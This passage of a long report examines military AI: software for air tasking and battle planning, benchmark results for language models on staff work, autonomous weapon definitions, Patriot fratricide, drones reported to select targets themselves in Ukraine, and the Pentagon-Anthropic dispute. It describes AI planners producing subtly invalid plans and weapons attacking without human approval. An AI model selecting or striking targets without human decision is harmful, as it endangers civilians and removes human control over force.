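| Assessment | During and after | Damage reports for the next cycle | Existing tools already help |

The work takes so long because each choice affects others. Destroying a bunker takes a different weapon than destroying a radar, and only some aircraft can carry each weapon. The aircraft may need escorts, jamming support and a tanker to refuel it in the air, and all of them need call signs and radio frequencies. If a planner moves one tanker, several missions may have to change. Adding targets after the list closes, 36 hours before flying, is therefore very hard. Forces keep some aircraft on alert for unexpected targets, but not enough to handle dozens.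 One of the study's authors saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, repeatedly lose patience with the delay.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to save the most time in target development, allocation and order writing. Allocation resembles the scheduling that parcel companies already automate. They think allocation might take a few hours, including review, instead of the present 12 to 18. They are much more cautious about using software to choose weapons and plan how to attack each target, because they believe this work still requires experienced people.

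The study estimates that software could speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours. These three middle stages last 24, 30 and 6 hours, but two of them overlap by 12 hours, so together they occupy 48 hours. Even if software completed them instantly, 24 hours would remain: 12 for guidance at the start and 12 between the release of the orders and the first flights. The study doesn't estimate how long a shortened cycle would take, and nobody has yet built the system it proposes.

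A shared record might also prevent some deaths. Headquarters often keep separate copies of the target list and of the *no-strike list*, which names places that forces must not attack. If staff learn that a building is a clinic and move it to the no-strike list, a planner with an outdated copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it. A single list that updates everywhere would prevent that error, but only if someone had identified the clinic.

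As with ammunition, the software would need records that individual units now keep. In the study's example, a program finds two suitable jets and two free pilots for a missile strike. Unless it also has the pilots' current qualifications, somebody still has to call the squadron and ask whether the pilots are allowed to fire that missile.

### Machine-drafted plans against staff officers

Before choosing a plan, staff draft several *courses of action*, each setting out who will do what, where and when. Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested software for drafting them in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. Companies get about two weeks to build or adapt tools, which military personnel then use on simulated problems.

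| Trial | People without the tools | With the tools | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, mid-2025 | Baseline | Decisions about seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Some machine plans would not have worked |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans valid | Under a minute | 97% valid for the best tool |
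| MASH, May 2026 | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in that time, by one officer's estimate | Analysis still under way when reported |

In DASH-2, the tools had to match aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used figures from Major General Robert Claude to calculate that they produced plans about 400 times as fast as the staff did. Claude added that some of the plans were not viable and that the mistakes were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of the software proposing infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. A tired officer could easily approve that plan, since everything else in it might be right.

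According to the official account, published by Air University, the software was about as accurate as people. This does not necessarily contradict Claude, because human plans fail too. The account also reports that two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. It adds that changing one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. At 70%, a batch of 300 would contain 90 invalid plans. No staff could check them all, so a second program would have to do most of the sorting, and the commander would depend on that program as well.

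Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, describes the DASH-3 trial. Six teams from industry and one from the Air Force squadron that hosted the trial worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems ranging from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled ship. The best tool produced valid plans about twice as often as the people did.

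Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the operators under time pressure and given them work outside their normal training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which the operators tended to forget under stress. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use, and there may not be time for that in a real war.

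The published comparison also sets the best tool against the typical human result. It would be fairer to include the tools' average score, or to compare the best tool with the best human team. The simulation only partly included weather, the source of the infrared mistake in DASH-2, and organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. Drafting courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force lists for producing an executable plan. If software did each of the 13 steps with 97% reliability, the errors were independent and nobody corrected them, only about 67% of plans would be free of mistakes.

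MASH, a larger trial in May 2026, began to join the steps, with one tool identifying what was in the area, another matching it with available forces and a third drafting plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, saying that his team could do five or six taskings in the time that one used to take. The Air Force announced the end of another sprint in September 2026, but its account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, gives no comparative figures. The trials provide strong evidence that software drafts plans faster, but the evidence that it drafts better ones comes largely from a single trial.

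An earlier Army experiment went further by playing the plans out. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo extracts from military doctrine, a description of the terrain and the position of every unit. The model then had to plan an attack across a river in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units against 17 hostile ones. A person could correct the draft in plain language, for instance by telling both aviation units to engage the enemy's aircraft. The researchers generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times.

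The best version, which used this feedback, scored on average 3.4% below a human expert and lost more friendly units. The expert steered units throughout the game, whereas each of the software's units received one order at the start, so part of the gap reflects a lack of control during the battle rather than poor planning. Chance plays little part in the game, so the 50 runs are closer to a test of five plans than of 50. The crude scoring system added ten points for each enemy unit destroyed, subtracted ten for each friendly unit lost, and did not account for civilians. The enemy mostly held fixed positions, so the software did not have to deal with an opponent who adapts.

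GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT's part in a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California. The Army says the tool could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. That may be true of drafting, but people would still need time to read and debate the plan.

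### What language models add and how they fail

Image models can label a vehicle but can't explain or draft an order. Language models let officers question Maven in ordinary English. They can also search documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections, suggest courses of action and help decide which intelligence an ally may see, usually a slow bureaucratic job. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. CSIS repeats the figures, but they are hard to assess without a published method.

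Relying on one supplier is a practical weakness. Maven's language functions ran on Anthropic's Claude because Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. When Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed in 2026 over limits on military use of Claude, the Pentagon could not easily switch to another model, since integrating one into classified systems takes a lot of work.

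*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the company Scale AI, is the most detailed public test of how current language models handle staff work. It covers *mission analysis*, in which staff define the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Each of 20 models read files on ten invented crises and wrote a brief on each crisis. The files contained gaps and conflicting figures. Military planners wrote 1,257 requirements for the briefs, and another language model checked the briefs against them.

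The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements. Briefs from the main group of models met 58% of the requirements that could be answered from a single document, 49% of those that meant combining several facts, and 33% of those that called for a judgement not stated in any document. In one scenario, American forces must protect Cuban civilians while headquarters separately prepares plans for regime change. A good brief has to explain that the two must be kept separate so that the protective mission doesn't look like an invasion.

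About six in ten failures were omissions, which are hard to catch because a reviewer has to already know what is missing. The models were especially weak at identifying what the commander needed to know and which decisions lay ahead. They also made about four mistakes per brief of the kinds planners had listed in advance, such as treating a moderately confident claim as a confirmed fact. With the vehicle by the warehouse, a summary might turn "probably a launcher" into "a launcher".

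These scores don't show that the models are worse than officers, because no officers wrote briefs for comparison. The marking is also open to dispute, since four planners who judged a sample of items agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the marking model's verdicts to theirs hardly changed the figure, so the model seems to mark about as consistently as another planner would.

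Some failures came from technical limits rather than poor judgement. The content filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cut off every brief it wrote on one crisis and four of five on another, in mid-sentence and without explanation. Military Strategy Magazine reports that language models in trials at the US Army War College could not calculate reliably and lacked real geographical reasoning and long-term memory. A planner needs all three abilities to work out whether a convoy can reach a bridge before dark.

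Developers can reduce some of these risks by making a model work from a checked set of data and leaving calculations to ordinary software. DASH-3's organisers said they saw no *hallucinations* (invented or irrelevant output) from its tools, which drew on a prepared briefing package. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would give language models only narrow tasks in the air tasking cycle, such as preparing versions of an order that allies are allowed to read. A person would still have to compare the result with the original, because a missing altitude restriction could put two aircraft in the same airspace.

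## Weapons that select and attack targets without approval

Some systems can attack without a person's approval, unlike the planning tools that the US Air Force has tested. Those tools cannot fire anything. They draft a plan that an officer reads, and no aircraft takes off until somebody approves it.

A small change can turn decision-support software into part of an autonomous weapon. In the example of the vehicle beside the warehouse, the software wrote a fire order, but the commander had to approve it. Suppose an engineer changes one setting so that the order goes straight to an automated rocket battery whenever the vehicle's score passes 0.9. The software and the battery now form an autonomous weapon, although the software is no better at telling launchers from lorries.

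### The experts' characterisation

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) has been trying to write a description of these weapons that governments can accept. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, covers any integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator set its target parameters. Despite the word "lethal" in the group's name, a system also counts if it destroys objects and kills nobody.

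The experts adopted their final report, with a revised characterisation, in the early hours of 5 September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Shortly before, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair read out how the group understood the new wording. The test is what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of its main function or its designers' purpose. The group had considered and rejected wording based on function or purpose.

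The chair also distinguished between a class of targets and a specific group. The characterisation applies when soldiers tell a weapon to attack tanks and it works out which ones. It does not apply when they identify a particular enemy formation and send the weapon against it, because people have then determined the targets. This working description has no legal force, and in November states agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports.

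Applied to some common cases, the characterisation gives these results.

| Case | Who picks the target | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends a strike that an officer must approve | The officer | No, if the system has no way to fire without approval |
| An air-defence system in automatic mode | The system, among objects that fit its settings | Yes, even if an operator is watching and can stop it |
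| A drone loses its link after the pilot has locked it onto one tank | The pilot | Probably not |
| A drone loses its link while searching an area for tanks | The drone | Yes |

Read literally, the capability test covers an air-defence system even when its operators have switched off the automatic function, because the system could still attack by itself if they switched it on. It also covers a drone with both a lock-on mode and a search mode, even when the pilot uses only the lock-on mode. A state therefore can't avoid the label by promising to leave a function off, but nobody can tell from the label alone whether a person chose the target in a particular attack. The December draft left room to exclude certain types of system later, and air defences that armed forces have owned for decades are an obvious candidate.

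### Patriot and Aegis

Patriot defends ground forces and bases, and Aegis defends warships. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how crews set up Aegis. Before an attack, the crew enters rules that define a threat by characteristics such as speed, height, direction and whether it answers an electronic request to identify itself. In the more cautious settings, a person must approve each shot. In the most automatic setting, the ship fires at whatever fits the rules unless someone stops it.

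The case for automatic fire is that a crew may not have time to approve each shot. A ship's radar can't detect a missile flying just above the waves until it comes over the horizon, about 25 kilometres away for an antenna 16 metres above the sea and a missile at 4 metres. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about 82 seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres a second in about 27. If the radar needs 10 seconds to establish a track and the interceptor needs 15 to reach the missile, the crew has about 57 seconds to decide about the slower missile and 2 about the faster one. If several arrive at once, no crew could approve each shot in time.

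During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the jet did not answer the identification signal. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and fired. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The battery crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats and had given little attention to false alarms.

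On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Scharre, the system showed a ballistic missile that probably did not exist, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to.

Both of these shots began with a false classification on a screen, although a person approved only the first. An approval step helps only if the person has a way to notice the error. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

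The board also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot mistakenly fired on only two of those flights, but it engaged just nine Iraqi missiles, so 18% of the 11 objects it fired at were friendly.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) makes the common argument that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor, but not in close ground combat. Ramos once led a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan and authorised fire on the wrong location after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all pointed to it. Two Rangers were wounded. He is surely right that targets are harder to identify on a street than in the sky. But the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft, and a classifier can misidentify a target even when the sensor data is clear.

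### Why jamming pushes drone makers towards autonomy

Air-defence crews hand decisions to a machine because they lack time, while drone makers in Ukraine do so mainly because pilots lose contact with their drones when jammers drown out the radio signal. Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian military expert, told Komersant Ukrainian that distance causes the same problem, because a faraway drone can drop below the radio horizon. Pilots have also become prime targets, which is another reason to want drones that don't need a pilot.

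How much autonomy a drone needs depends on when it loses its link to the pilot. At 20 metres a second, a drone that loses contact 400 metres from a tank has 20 seconds left to fly. The pilot can see and mark the tank before the link fails, so the drone only has to follow it. A reporter for WhoWhatWhy watched the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law test such a system on an old Lada car. The operator locked onto the car, the drone dived by itself, and the operator took back control just before impact. If the link had been jammed, the drone would still have followed the car, but the operator could not have stopped it.

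If jamming begins five kilometres out, the drone still has more than four minutes to fly, and the pilot may not have seen a target yet. A vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 2.8 kilometres in that time. The drone can hit a building by flying to fixed coordinates, but it has to find a moving target itself.

Jammers also block satellite navigation, so drones need another way to navigate. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose carefully tuned device became obsolete within three months. The team then built a navigation system that uses a neural network and a camera, so the drone can continue without any radio or satellite link. A drone with a camera and a computer for navigation already carries much of the hardware it would need to choose targets.

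Weapons that select their own targets can choose badly. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Russia and Ukraine both had trouble with such systems in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) nevertheless reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose targets when jamming cuts off the operator, and that British officials are considering whether humans must always make that choice.

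### The ten Ukrainian drones

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy event that Ukraine had once let drones kill without a person's approval. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten quadcopters flew to the front, cut their communications link and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which onboard software searched for targets and attacked them. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

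The evidence that the autonomous drones killed anyone is thin. The Slovenian article *Potrjeno* (2026) reports that there is no footage from those drones. Other drones flew over the area afterwards and found dead Russian soldiers. The scenes looked like those that ordinary attack drones leave, so the Ukrainians concluded that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers. But this part of the front was heavily contested, and a body seen from the air doesn't show which weapon killed the soldier or when. Images of the same ground taken just before the test would have made the inference much stronger.

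Kokhanovskyy said the drones were not his company's and described the test as a one-off. He may well have known about it, but he is a single source who sells drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed his account. Ukrainian officials at the event said Ukraine forbids AI from making the final decision to attack, partly because of the danger to its own troops.

Small Wars Journal suggests that this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. That is doubtful, because a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that drones able to attack without a data link had hunted retreating fighters in Libya. The panel did not establish that the drones had killed anyone while operating without that link.

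### The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia

The second report has more physical evidence behind it and concerns civilians. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. A New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), attributes the claim that the drone was autonomous to Ukrainian military commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They say people programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, and that it then selected its exact target, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall before reaching the target.

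Investigators who examined this and other drones used in the city reported three main findings, and each supports a different conclusion.

- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas, and air-defence crews picked up no radio signals from the group of about six. This rules out a pilot on a radio link. It doesn't show that the drone chose a target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either.
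- They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, loaded with images of the terrain. This shows that they could navigate by sight, which a drone with a fixed target might also do.
- The computers were not encrypted, and officials say the code listed the types of object that the drone had learned to recognise and attack. Only this finding points directly to target selection.

The most important evidence is the code, but the public has only officials' description of it. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its product, but this does not show how the modules were used, and the photographs came from two other drones that had failed to explode. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Accounts differ on whether investigators recovered a module from that drone. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson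 Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that modules came from this attack as well as from intact drones, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* mentions only the wreckage of other drones.

Russia was probably testing self-targeting drones in the city. It is plausible that this drone was one of them, since it flew with a silent group of the same type, but outsiders have not verified it. The immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been bad navigation, because the drone failed to clear an apartment building while flying toward a civilian gas station that people had chosen as the target. The deaths therefore don't show that the software mistook people for a target.

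Even if every detail is right, the drone is hard to classify under the experts' characterisation. One could argue that people had already determined a specific group of targets, the tanks at one gas station. But the officials describe code that recognised a type of object. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it detected at the end of its route, it was selecting a target within a class, and it would be an autonomous weapon under the chair's reading.

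Ukraine has tested a target-selecting system of its own against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the image recognition of attacking drones.

### Systems that keep learning

As far as anyone has reported, the drones in both cases ran fixed models, trained before deployment. A *continual-learning* system keeps updating its model with new data after deployment. This could help an army whose enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks. However, *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an opinion article by the researcher Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security Newswire, argues that continual learning undermines the testing commanders rely on.

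To be 95% confident that a model wrongly identifies fewer than 1% of targets, testers need about 300 independent trials without an error, because a model with a 1% error rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. If the model is fixed, they can run these trials once and the result holds for every copy, provided that wartime conditions resemble those of the test. If the model updates itself every night, the result applies only to the version that was tested. If ten drones each learn from their own flights, there are soon ten different models, and each would need its own 300 trials.

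The new data may also be wrong. People label the pictures that engineers use to train an image model, but a drone at the front often has no one to confirm whether the lorry it has just destroyed was really a launcher. If it records the attack as a success, it becomes more likely to attack the next lorry. An enemy who understands this can use decoys to mislead it. Learning new examples can also make a neural network worse at tasks it used to do well, so a drone that has learned to spot tanks under netting might get worse at recognising ambulances.

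It is safer to keep the model fixed during missions, collect the data, retrain the model at base, and test the new version before sending it to the front. The experts' draft of December 2025 took a similar approach. Under it, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters through real-time machine learning without human intervention, and should review modifications that significantly affect how it chooses or attacks targets. Retraining and testing between missions delays updates, and if an army takes three months to approve one, the enemy may already have learned to defeat it.

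## The case for rapid adoption under existing law

Supporters of rapid adoption consider a three-month wait for a software update dangerous in itself. They argue that the enemy will not wait, that overloaded staffs already make fatal mistakes, and that better information can spare civilians. They also see no need for a new treaty, because the law of armed conflict already binds any commander who uses a new weapon. The United States makes this case most fully. Britain and Russia accept much of it, and China accepts part.

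### The argument in its supporters' words

"Our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop," a British defence official told the Financial Times in 2026, according to Semafor. American officers put the same fear into doctrine in April 2026, when they approved a new version of their targeting manual without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the manual states that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

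Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says the Pentagon's own procedures are too slow. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said on 30 September 2026, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply drones and robots to all the services (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Its planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the planners wrote, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

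*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a Pentagon memorandum that applies this thinking to the daily work of approving weapons that shoot down drones. Officials who approve these weapons must now treat delay as an operational risk and give written reasons for any refusal. Lawyers generally have 10 days to finish a review once they have the information they need. The memorandum does not change the rules on when troops may fire. Treating delay as a risk is sensible for a base that drones might attack tonight, but the policy also puts pressure on the reviewer, who has to justify a refusal to a task force whose job is to get the equipment into use.

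To support the argument about overloaded staffs, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the strikes on the Belgrade embassy and the Kunduz hospital as mistakes that commanders made despite large staffs and careful procedures. They point out that software can process more information than a person and can run without rest. The Kunduz hospital was on a no-strike list that the aircraft's crew did not have, so a shared record might well have prevented that attack. But American target databases still showed the Belgrade embassy at its old address, so faster software would have repeated that error more quickly.

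In a 2018 paper submitted to the Geneva talks, the American delegation argued that autonomy could help spare civilians. It listed munitions that disable themselves if they miss, software that warns commanders where civilians are, and more accurate aiming. It also argued that robots could reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop, while a robot can wait to see what the driver does because waiting does not risk a soldier's life. Engineers already know how to build self-destruct fuses, but the other benefits depend on how well software recognises civilians and whether commanders use the extra time and accuracy to be more careful.

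The claim about rivals is persuasive for some weapons and weak for others. A ship's crew with two seconds to stop a missile has no realistic alternative to automatic fire, but a staff choosing which buildings to bomb tomorrow does have a realistic alternative to automation, whatever the enemy's staff is doing. The legal duty to protect civilians also applies even when the enemy ignores the law.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

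The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, and its latest update was in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon much as the Red Cross does. It defines a *semi-autonomous* weapon as one that attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. As in the Geneva chair's reading, a whole class of targets, such as tanks, does not count as a specific group.

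Both kinds of weapon must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. They must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must break it off or request further instructions from the operator. Operators need controls they can understand and a clear way to switch functions on and off. Lawyers must review each weapon.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials twice, once before formal development begins and once before troops receive the weapon. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research in the first round and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy secretary can waive the whole procedure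 in cases of urgent military need.

Applied to some typical weapons, the rules work out as follows.

| Weapon | Senior approval? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that can only follow the tank its pilot has marked | No | It is semi-autonomous and has no other mode |
| The same drone with an added mode that searches for tanks | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough to require review |
| A supervised system that shoots down missiles heading for a crewed ship | No | The directive exempts supervised local defence against objects |
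| A supervised gun that selects and shoots people approaching a base | Yes | The exemption does not cover attacks on people |
| Software that ranks targets and has no weapon attached | Probably not | The directive applies only to weapon systems |

The last row leaves out much of the software that armed forces use most. A program that finds, ranks and assigns targets can influence hundreds of attacks without being a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

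### Why judgement is not the same as approval

The directive's central requirement is that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve each attack, though many people read it that way. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that attack with no further input from an operator, and the rest of the document explains how to get one approved. When the 2023 version came out, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

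Commanders can exercise judgement before the weapon is switched on. The automated rocket battery, for example, fires at any vehicle scoring above 0.9 for "launcher". A commander might activate it for two hours over a valley that civilians have left, after seeing tests on vehicles like the enemy's. Nobody would look at the individual vehicles before the battery fired, but the commander would have chosen the place, the time, the type of target and the acceptable risk of error. That could well count as an appropriate level of judgement, though activating the same battery over a town full of lorries probably would not.

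The wording is flexible because it has to cover both a ship's missile defences and a drone that hunts tanks. But the directive gives no measure of what is appropriate, so officials in the department that wants the weapon decide. An outsider who sees only the final approval cannot tell how demanding the officials were.

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never been on a fixed schedule before. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* urged officials to tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous,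 supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

### The January memorandum and the final human decision

Hegseth set the current pace in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, which called for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". He treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than using models whose behaviour does not perfectly match their users' intentions. He also gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" terms to contracts for AI services, so that the law rather than the supplier would limit how the armed forces used a model.

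Existing rules are adequate safeguards only if somebody applies them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO review, published in October, of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not match the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems once in use. The office that helps staff to follow the principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts. The sample is too small to represent all the projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The findings still weaken the claim that the existing safeguards are enough, because the Pentagon is speeding up adoption while leaving most of that office's posts unfilled.

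Senior officers have tried to reassure the public. On 11 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote on X, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could do work in seconds that used to take hours or days.

Cooper's promise is stricter than the directive, which lets a weapon make that choice if it passes the reviews. It also fits poorly with the manual that the Joint Staff approved a month later. According to NDTV, the manual says humans are currently in the loop but predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put humans on the loop. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

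When asked about the manual, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Patriot and Aegis can select and strike targets by themselves in their automatic modes, so the statement is true only if their older, rule-based software does not count as AI. Cooper was most likely describing how his command was using tools such as Maven in that war. A later commander could change the practice without violating the directive.

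### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" had already caused a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, but that September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

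Neither side gave way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" a demand for unrestricted access, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He accepted that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions, and said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He argued that today's models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was concerned that a supplier could stop the armed forces from doing something lawful. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, later wrote that the department "will NEVER compromise on national security".

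The government then took several measures:

- On 4 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws. Officials had mostly used that label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.
- The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.
- Trump's June memorandum told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains.

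Breaking Defense reports that the National Security Agency uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos and that the June memorandum allows a waiver for it.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and has so far won one case and lost the other. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, and struck down one designation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block national-security work. The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns a supplier's conduct, whatever its motives.

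The judges disagreed over the meaning of a few words in the law, which covers the risk that someone might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which includes restrictions that a company openly builds into its product. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic says the majority's reading could make almost any government contractor a supply chain risk.

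On 13 October the company asked for a rehearing by either the same panel or the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work, but the ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the federal government.

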